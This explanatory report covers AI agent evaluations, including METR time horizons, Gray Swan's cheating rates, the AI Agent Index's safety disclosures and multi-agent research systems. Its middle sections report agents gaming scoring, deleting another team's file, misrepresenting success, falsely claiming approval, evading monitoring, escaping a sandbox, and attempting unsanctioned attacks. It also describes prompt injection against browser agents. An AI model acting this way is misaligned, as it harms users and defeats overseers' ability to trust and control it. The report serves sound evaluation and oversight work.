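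The name "time horizon" can be misleading because it refers to the time a human would need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, because someone who already knew the code would need less time.

Cheating can inflate these figures, so METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, has people review them and changes scores where necessary. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If half of all runs on such tasks passed and 16% of those passes involved cheating, the true success rate would be 42%.

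By May 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best agents, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it published results from harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

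Models did less well on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

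The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake in METR's own analysis lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

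The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

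### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, measures how agents behave during a task, whereas time horizons measure whether they can do it. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's design and reports results for models from several developers.

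| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The job would have passed a check of free disk space.

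The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. With so few repeats, small differences between models could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place near the top is uncertain. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Models from the same developer also differ widely, so a buyer can't assume that a good result for one Google model applies to another.

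The rates describe only Gray Swan's scenarios, so a low rate does not rule out other kinds of misconduct. A few months earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of the table. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which AI models simulated everything the agent dealt with, so no real computer was at risk. GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks beyond its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off one of the model's safeguards, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what it would attempt without them. OpenAI may also have changed the model's behaviour by version 6.2, so the result may not apply to that version.

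### Refusing in a chat and behaving well at work

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and chatbot testers count how often the models refuse. An agent may behave differently because the harmful purpose may not show in any one message. Kaptein and colleagues note that someone can lead an agent to a violation through a series of steps that each look innocent. Agents can also cause harm when nobody requests it. The agent that deleted the other team's file had a legitimate instruction, so training it to refuse bad requests would not have helped.

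Gray Swan tests some models in both ways. In its chat tests, people's attempts to get around a model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. The three models rank in the same order for cheating. On a different test, however, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions planted in material an agent reads, according to Faisal, although they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

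These tests use different tasks, so they can't show whether a model refuses less often as an agent than in a chat. To find out, a tester would have to give the model the same harmful request both as a chat question and as a job with tools. For the job, the tester would have to record how far the agent got as well as whether it refused, since an agent that accepts the job and fails does less harm than one that finishes it.

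### From the sandbox to real work

Bad behavior in a sandbox test is better evidence of how an agent will act in real use than good behavior is. An agent that deletes another team's file in a test, under ordinary instructions, could do the same at a company that gives it similar access. A company learns less if the agent leaves the file alone, because the company's own files, permissions and instructions may tempt the agent in ways the test did not.

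High scores for ability need similar caution. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance fell substantially when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But even if they were several times too high, a manager who used a benchmark horizon to decide what to delegate would expect far too much of the agent.

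*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines how agents behaved in 8,600 real sessions. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. At those rates, a team that runs 200 sessions a week should expect about four severe cases of each kind per week. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without authorisation, or claimed that a reviewing agent had approved work when it had not.

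METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and deception. The list shows that these failures also happen outside experiments, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 44 cases or how many others went unnoticed.

The owner of a project can prevent some of this harm without relying on the agent's honesty. The owner can set the service that stores the code to accept changes to the main version only after a named person has approved them. An agent's false claim of approval then has no effect, as long as the agent can't use that person's account or change the setting.

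Other test conditions can also fail to hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. A cheating rate measured on an agent working alone may also not hold once it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents that rarely cheat alone cheat most of the time after seeing a teammate do it.

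## Thirty agents on the market: the AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, covers 30 products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Codex. Seven researchers recorded what each developer had made public about its product's design, abilities, user controls and safety tests. They ran no tests of their own, so the index is much more useful for learning what a buyer or regulator could find out about these products than for judging how safe they were.

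### How 95 candidates became 30

The researchers used AI models to search for agents and checked the results against existing databases, which left them with 95 candidates. A product had to pass four tests of agency to stay on the list. The thresholds below come from the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, and the examples of failure are illustrative.

| Test | Threshold | A system that would fail |
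|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works with minimal human oversight | A writing aid that waits for approval after every sentence |
| Goal complexity | Plans ahead, sets subgoals and makes at least three tool calls on its own | A chatbot that runs one web search per question |
| Acting on the environment | Has write access and chooses among tools | A research assistant that can only read pages |
| Generality | Handles a range of related tasks | A program that only reschedules dental appointments |

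Only one of these thresholds contains a number, so the researchers had to use judgment for the rest. Three tool calls is a low threshold, since the coding agent in the delivery-charge example made five before it changed the faulty line.

A product also needed some public or commercial prominence. It met this requirement if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if the developer belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. The product also had to be publicly available, work off the shelf and be general-purpose. These criteria can leave out well-known products. Cursor, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, was among the 95 candidates but not the final 30.

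### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

The AI Agent Index sorts the products into three groups and places them on Feng and colleagues' scale of user control, which runs from level 1 (the user operates the agent) to level 5 (the user only observes).

| Group | Products | Example | Typical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity's Comet | 4 to 5 |
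| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | HubSpot's Breeze Agents | 1 to 2 during set-up, 3 to 5 once running |

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It used a browser and a command line on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, it needed the user's input for certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart. The user could take over the browser, hand it back, or stop the agent at any time.

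Users of Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, have less chance to intervene. Once they send a request, it is hard to do so until Comet finishes. The owner of a website that Comet visits may also want to stop it, but has to recognise it first. Six of the 30 products made their web traffic look like that of a person using an ordinary browser, and Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from.

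HubSpot sells marketing and sales software, and its customers build Breeze agents by filling in templates. An employee makes the decisions during set-up. Afterwards the agent can start by itself, for example when a customer record changes, and finish without anyone's approval. A mistake in the template recurs every time a record changes, perhaps long after the employee last looked at it. The researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent in Breeze or three other products.

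Products vary a good deal around the typical levels. The *2025 AI Agent Index* puts OpenAI's Atlas browser at levels 2 to 4, mostly below the range for its group. Perplexity's chat product is at level 2 in ordinary use and level 5 in Deep Research mode. A buyer can't judge how much control the user will have from the brand, or even from the type of product.

### What developers published about safety

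The AI Agent Index records eight kinds of public safety information for each product: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks considered, the results of safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmark scores, rewards for people who report flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 products, 135 of the 240 fields (56%) had no public information. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi had information in only one each.

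A blank under "known incidents" can mean that nothing has gone wrong. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight products, which leaves 22 blanks. Without that field, the share of entries with no public information falls only to 54% (113 of 210), so the overall finding holds.

Enterprise agents had the most blank fields, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat applications at 44%. The University of Cambridge's February press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, instead ranked browser agents worst, at 64%. It seems to have swapped two groups, since the five browser agents have 40 fields between them and no whole number of blanks out of 40 rounds to 64%.

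Half of the products were covered by a published safety framework, usually a company-wide document about how the developer manages risk. But for 25 of the 30, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about testing by outsiders. Many enterprise vendors pointed to security certifications. HubSpot had also hired a firm to try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results. Such checks can show that a vendor stores customer data carefully, but not whether an agent will email that data to the wrong customer.

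The best-known finding is that only four agents had safety evaluations of their own, published in a "system card", a document in which a developer reports tests and risks. The four are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count is generous, because Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not among the 30 products listed on the AI Agent Index website, and the evidence for Claude Code comes from a section on agents in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Staufer and colleagues count only two such cards in their case study of ChatGPT Agent. On any of these counts, at least 26 of the 30 products had no such card.

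ChatGPT Agent's card is an example of what the others lacked. OpenAI ran tests on the agent, including for resistance to prompt injection, hacking skill and ability to do research engineering. An outside organisation, SecureBio, tested whether it could help someone cause biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice do this, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. It also launched the agent with memory turned off, a product decision that tests of the model alone could not have covered.

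### Why a tested model can sit inside an untested product

Most vendors in the index build on another company's model, so they can point to safety tests that company has published. Leon Staufer, who led the index, told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" this way while disclosing little about the agent itself.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model will help a stranger steal a password, and the model refuses every time. Another company then builds a browser agent on that model. While logged in to the user's email, the agent opens a web page containing hidden instructions to find the latest login code and paste it into a form. The original test had no inbox, hostile page or form, and the request came openly from the person typing, so the perfect score is very weak evidence of what the agent will do here.

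In 2025 security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Perplexity's Comet carry out commands, and that other attacks could extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

An agent's safety, like its ability scores, depends on the harness as well as the model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, adds the environment in which they run as a third factor. Two papers from later in 2026 measured the harness's effect. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that a model's refusals often weakened when it ran inside a harness for scientific work, although some harnesses left them intact. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with planted instructions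 and found that attacks on the same model could succeed about four times as often in one harness as in another.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a bank or insurer treat tests of the model as supporting evidence. A strong result can reduce what the institution has to demonstrate for itself, but the institution still has to test the agent in its own setup.

It's often unclear who should do that testing. With Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the harness, and the customer sets the instructions, triggers and permissions. OpenAI can't anticipate every customer's set-up, and customers have no way to retrain the model. The agent isn't complete until the customer has configured it, so testing it probably falls to the party with the least experience of testing AI. Enterprise platform vendors often leave the choice of guardrails to the customer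 as well.

### Many brands, three model families

Almost all the products outside China run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Among the developers in the index, only those three companies and the Chinese developers run their own models. Nine products let the customer choose among models from different suppliers. Breeze chooses a model automatically and supports only OpenAI's.

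Products with different names and prices can therefore have the same weakness. If an update makes a model more willing to obey instructions hidden in web pages, every product that adopts the update will have the problem, even if its developers changed nothing else. A change like the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too agreeable could spread the same way. An outage or a price rise would also affect every product that uses the model.

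Two products that share a model are also less useful as checks on each other. Suppose a company screens invoices for fraud with agents from two brands, and each agent misses 5% of the fraudulent ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.25% of the fraudulent invoices (0.05 × 0.05). If both run on one model and miss the same invoices, the figure is 5%, and the second check catches nothing the first missed. Real pairs of products probably fall in between, because their instructions and tools differ. The AI Agent Index documents the shared dependence but does not measure how often products fail together.

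Vendors can limit the damage from a shared fault by giving their agents fewer tools. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that concentration also has an advantage, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models and a repair to one of them can improve many products at once.

### What the index leaves out, and what has changed

Because the researchers used only public information, a blank field can mean that a developer never ran a test or that it kept the results private. They tried to find out which by sending every company its draft entries in December 2025 and allowing about four weeks for corrections. About 23% responded, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The researchers also relied on documents in English and Chinese, so they may have missed safety information in other languages.

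The index covers products that the public could use by 31 December 2025. It excludes specialised agents, such as those built only for lawyers, and systems that AI companies run internally. Even with a later cutoff, it would have excluded the OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The newer index is also a poor guide to whether disclosure is improving, because the first edition included a number of agents from academic groups and the researchers later rewrote most of the questions. That edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems and found that 19.4% disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Those figures look worse than the newer ones.

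Staufer and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in June 2026 with some revised counts. For example, the number of products with known incidents or security concerns rose from five in the February announcement to eight. The index's website still presents the 2025 edition as the latest, but some products have changed since. OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*. It has also withdrawn ChatGPT Agent, and a help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Agent was one of the few agents with its own system card, and the index has no entry for ChatGPT Work.

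## When several agents do better than one: Anthropic's Research feature and a Google experiment

Some products that look like one agent to the user run several. In mid-2025, when a user asked Claude's Research feature a broad question, one agent planned the work, others searched at the same time, and the user got a single report. In Anthropic's tests, this team did much better than an agent working alone. It also used several times as much computation, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from teamwork. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to find out in a larger experiment that gave teams and single agents the same amount of computation.

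### How Research divided a question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, gives the example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The system handled such a request in five steps.

1. The lead agent drew up a plan and saved it outside its context window, in case the window grew past 200,000 tokens and the harness cut part of it off.
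2. It started several subagents, usually three to five at once, and gave each a part of the question.
3. Each subagent searched, assessed the results and searched again, all within its own context window. It then sent its findings to the lead agent.
4. The lead agent combined the findings and started more subagents if something was missing.
5. Another agent matched the claims in the report to their sources.

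The team found the board members. A single agent, which had to run its searches one after another, did not.

Separate context windows let the team read far more than one agent could hold at a time, but the lead agent received only what the subagents passed on. The subagents couldn't communicate with each other, and the lead agent had to wait for a whole batch to finish before redirecting any of them.

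Delegating well was difficult. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's prompt. For example, a simple fact needed one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each.

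Anthropic began testing with about 20 questions and had a model grade the reports for accuracy, completeness and the quality of their sources. People who tried the system noticed something the automated tests had missed: the agents tended to choose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more reliable sources such as academic papers. A report could therefore cite a source for every claim and still be wrong. The Research feature mainly searches and reads, so, like a chatbot, it can cause harm mostly through what people do with its answers. A user can check a claim by opening the cited pages, but can't tell from the report what a subagent found and left out.

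### What the 90.2% gain measures

On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic gives no scores, but the figure is presumably relative, so a rise from 40% to 76% would be a 90% gain. If so, and if the maximum score is 100%, Opus 4 alone scored at most 53% (100/1.902), which means the test was hard for it.

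Anthropic also reports that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The team therefore used about 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent (15/4). Its score per token, relative to the single agent's, was

1.902 / 3.75 ≈ 0.51

On average, a token bought about half as much performance in the team. The additional tokens did worse than that average, since 2.75 times the single agent's tokens added 0.902 times its score:

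0.902 / 2.75 ≈ 0.33

These figures are rough because the token counts describe Anthropic's general experience and may not match token use in the test that produced the 90.2% figure. Even with a low return per token, several agents can be worth paying for if one agent can't answer the question at all. They can also be worth it for speed, since running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

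The team in this comparison had more tokens as well as more agents. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have needed to give one agent as many tokens as the team, or have several agents each answer the whole question and then take a vote. Anthropic itself says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

Anthropic supports this with results from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The arrangement of the agents can therefore explain little of the variance, except by making them use more tokens or tools. But this is a correlation from a different test than the one that produced the 90.2% figure, and it doesn't show that a single agent would do as well with the same number of tokens.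 A single agent's context window fills up, and Anthropic argues for a team largely because each agent has its own window.

### The experiment at Google and MIT

Kim and colleagues set out to vary only the model and the arrangement of agents, while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The first version of their study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each being one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. A 2026 revision covered 260. Its nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five arrangements and six benchmarks would make 270, but Anthropic withdrew one model before the researchers could run it on the last two benchmarks.

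The five arrangements were a single agent and the four patterns of communication that Kim and colleagues define. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Set-up | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent, up to 10 steps | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work apart; the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
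| Centralised | A lead agent directs three subagents for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs subagents that can also exchange some messages | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The Research feature was closest to the centralised arrangement, which on average did no better than a single agent. But results varied widely between benchmarks. The last two columns of the table below show the relative change from the single agent's score.

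| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
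| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in a Minecraft-like world | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. Each could start without the others' results, and the lead agent could then combine their findings.

In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up a recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task, even though only one agent had real work to do.

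BrowseComp-Plus is the benchmark most like the work Research did, and there the centralised team gained almost nothing. The decentralised team did best, gaining 9.2%. This suggests that searching the web in parallel isn't enough to produce a 90% gain without a larger budget. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because the models, questions and harness all differed.

### What coordination costs

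A message between agents uses tokens twice, once when one agent writes it and again when another reads it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts both uses and argues that a team should be compared with the best single agent possible on the same total budget.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, every arrangement had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. That came to about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent, 170 for a centralised team and 110 for a hybrid team. Team members used part of their smaller allowance to reason about each other's messages.

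The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents and T the number of turns. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. These are extrapolations from a few small arrangements, and the researchers tried no more than nine agents. In those trials, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from going beyond five.

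The budgets may have been less equal than they sound. Kim and colleagues report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams. The two had almost the same success rate, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The experiment therefore seems to have matched the tokens agents spent on reasoning, but not everything they read and wrote. If so, the teams had an advantage and still did no better on average.

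### The 45% threshold

A team has less to add when one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues turned this into a rule by fitting an equation to all 260 results. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that point, the equation predicts that more agents will help, and above it that they will hurt.

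The exact position of the threshold is uncertain, because the 0.040 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The −0.236 is also uncertain. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the number was no longer statistically significant. They still describe the threshold as their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remained significant. But that result shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for any arrangement of agents, not that teams stop helping at 45% or at any other point.

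The benchmarks also show that a team doesn't always help when a single agent scores low. Single agents scored about 35% on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but a centralised team did 80.8% better on Finance Agent and 19.2% worse on Terminal-Bench. Whether the task divides into separate parts probably matters at least as much as the single-agent score.

The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), is more cautious. In it, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. They report that it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%). Each case tested one model on only 20 tasks from either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, and the comparison used whichever of the four teams had done best.

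### What error amplification means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams got 17 times as many answers wrong. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have had only 1.87 times as many failures (1/0.534).

The study has two measures with similar names. Task-level amplification compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

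A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

For the independent arrangement, the averages give 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18, which is 18% more failures. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' trajectories. The figure was 7.8 for decentralised teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams.

The proposed explanation is that no agent in an independent team checks another's work, so every mistake goes straight into the result. Suppose three agents each write a third of a report, and each has a 10% chance of making a mistake. If software joins the parts without checking them, 27% of reports will contain a mistake (1 − 0.9³). If a lead agent catches two-thirds of the mistakes before the parts are joined, about 10% will.

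A lead agent can be good at noticing what is missing. Single agents left out information they needed in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But teams can also fail in ways a single agent can't, for example when one agent misreads another's message or two agents take on the same job. Such failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had more complicated rules for exchanging messages.

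Trace-level amplification alone did not help predict scores once the equation included the other measures of coordination. It was associated with lower scores on tasks where a single agent was already strong, and this association remained in the check that weakened the 45% threshold. The figures are evidence that checking matters, but a company can't use them to estimate how many of a team's answers will be wrong.

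The independent arrangement was also unusually weak, because it put the agents' answers side by side in the result without comparing them or taking a vote. A company that has three agents answer the same question and takes the majority answer would be using a different system.

### How well the equation predicts

The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations it was not fitted to. A version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little.

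The equation was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It correctly identified the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so a company can infer little from this about how well the equation would work for a new kind of task.

The equation did badly on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three, the equation predicted that a hybrid team would do best, with a score of 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and with each model either a centralised or a decentralised team did better.

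The same trial gave more support to the 45% threshold. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, and its best team added only 3 points. The two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone, and the best team for each added 14 points.

Developers have since released much stronger models than any of these. The threshold is still relevant because it depends on how well one agent does a given task. As models improve, a single agent scores above 45% on more tasks, but people then give agents harder ones.

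### Later tests with equal budgets

Several studies in 2026 tested whether teams still do better when a single agent gets the same resources. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They gave each system the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With 100 tokens, it averaged 29% and a debating team averaged 37%, but no system could do much useful reasoning with so few tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the debating team 38%.

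Equal budgets were hard to enforce. A single agent running on a Gemini model tended to stop thinking well before it had used its budget, whereas a team did more thinking because it made several calls. A tester who matched only the budget limits would have given the team an advantage without noticing.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that

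I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal reader with all the material will therefore do at least as well as one with only the messages.

Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, so a good set of summaries may be more useful to them than the full material. By this argument, teams should help when there is more to read than one agent can use well. Research's tasks fit that description much better than short factual questions do.

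A simpler alternative to a team of agents is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine earlier studies, including Kim and colleagues'. A team had beaten a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a vote among several separate answers. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so these numbers don't represent the whole field.

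Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, while a vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with fewer tokens. The difference is too small to show which method is more accurate, but the debate did no better despite using more tokens.

Yang and Shi (2026) provide the most direct test of the 45% threshold in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* They ran about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In each team, a lead agent spoke to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in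 the other. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

Much of the loss came from the teams running out of tokens, even though their limit was four times what a single agent typically used. Without a limit, one of those two teams matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did, while the other still lost by 10 points.

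However, this team had a serious flaw. The lead agent couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist or gave the wrong details. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the lead agent's orders for changes exactly as written. In a small trial, showing the lead agent the definitions raised that to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. The result therefore shows how easily a team can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about well-built teams. When the researchers used a different model to play the simulated customer, the tie became a 10-point gain for the team.

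Customer service also suits a team poorly because the work can't be divided in advance. The customer supplies facts one at a time, and each can change what the agent should do next. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not recommending teams for most programming, where the parts of a job depend on one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

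None of these studies repeated Anthropic's test with equal budgets, but they make it unlikely that using several agents alone produced most of the 90.2% improvement. The strongest remaining case for several agents is a question like the one about board members, which has many separate parts and more material than fits in one context window.

### What a test of one agent misses

Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for several, so a test of a single agent gives some information about a team built from it. But the test can't show whether the team will do better or worse than the single agent, as the results for financial analysis and command-line jobs make clear.

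A model's skill is also a poor guide to how well it cooperates. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 study, tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models held back information that would have helped the others, although they gained nothing by doing so. A small reward for sharing improved their results.

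Agents can also agree on wrong answers more often when they debate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, all five debating agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered without seeing each other's work. A person who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust a wrong answer much more often after a debate.

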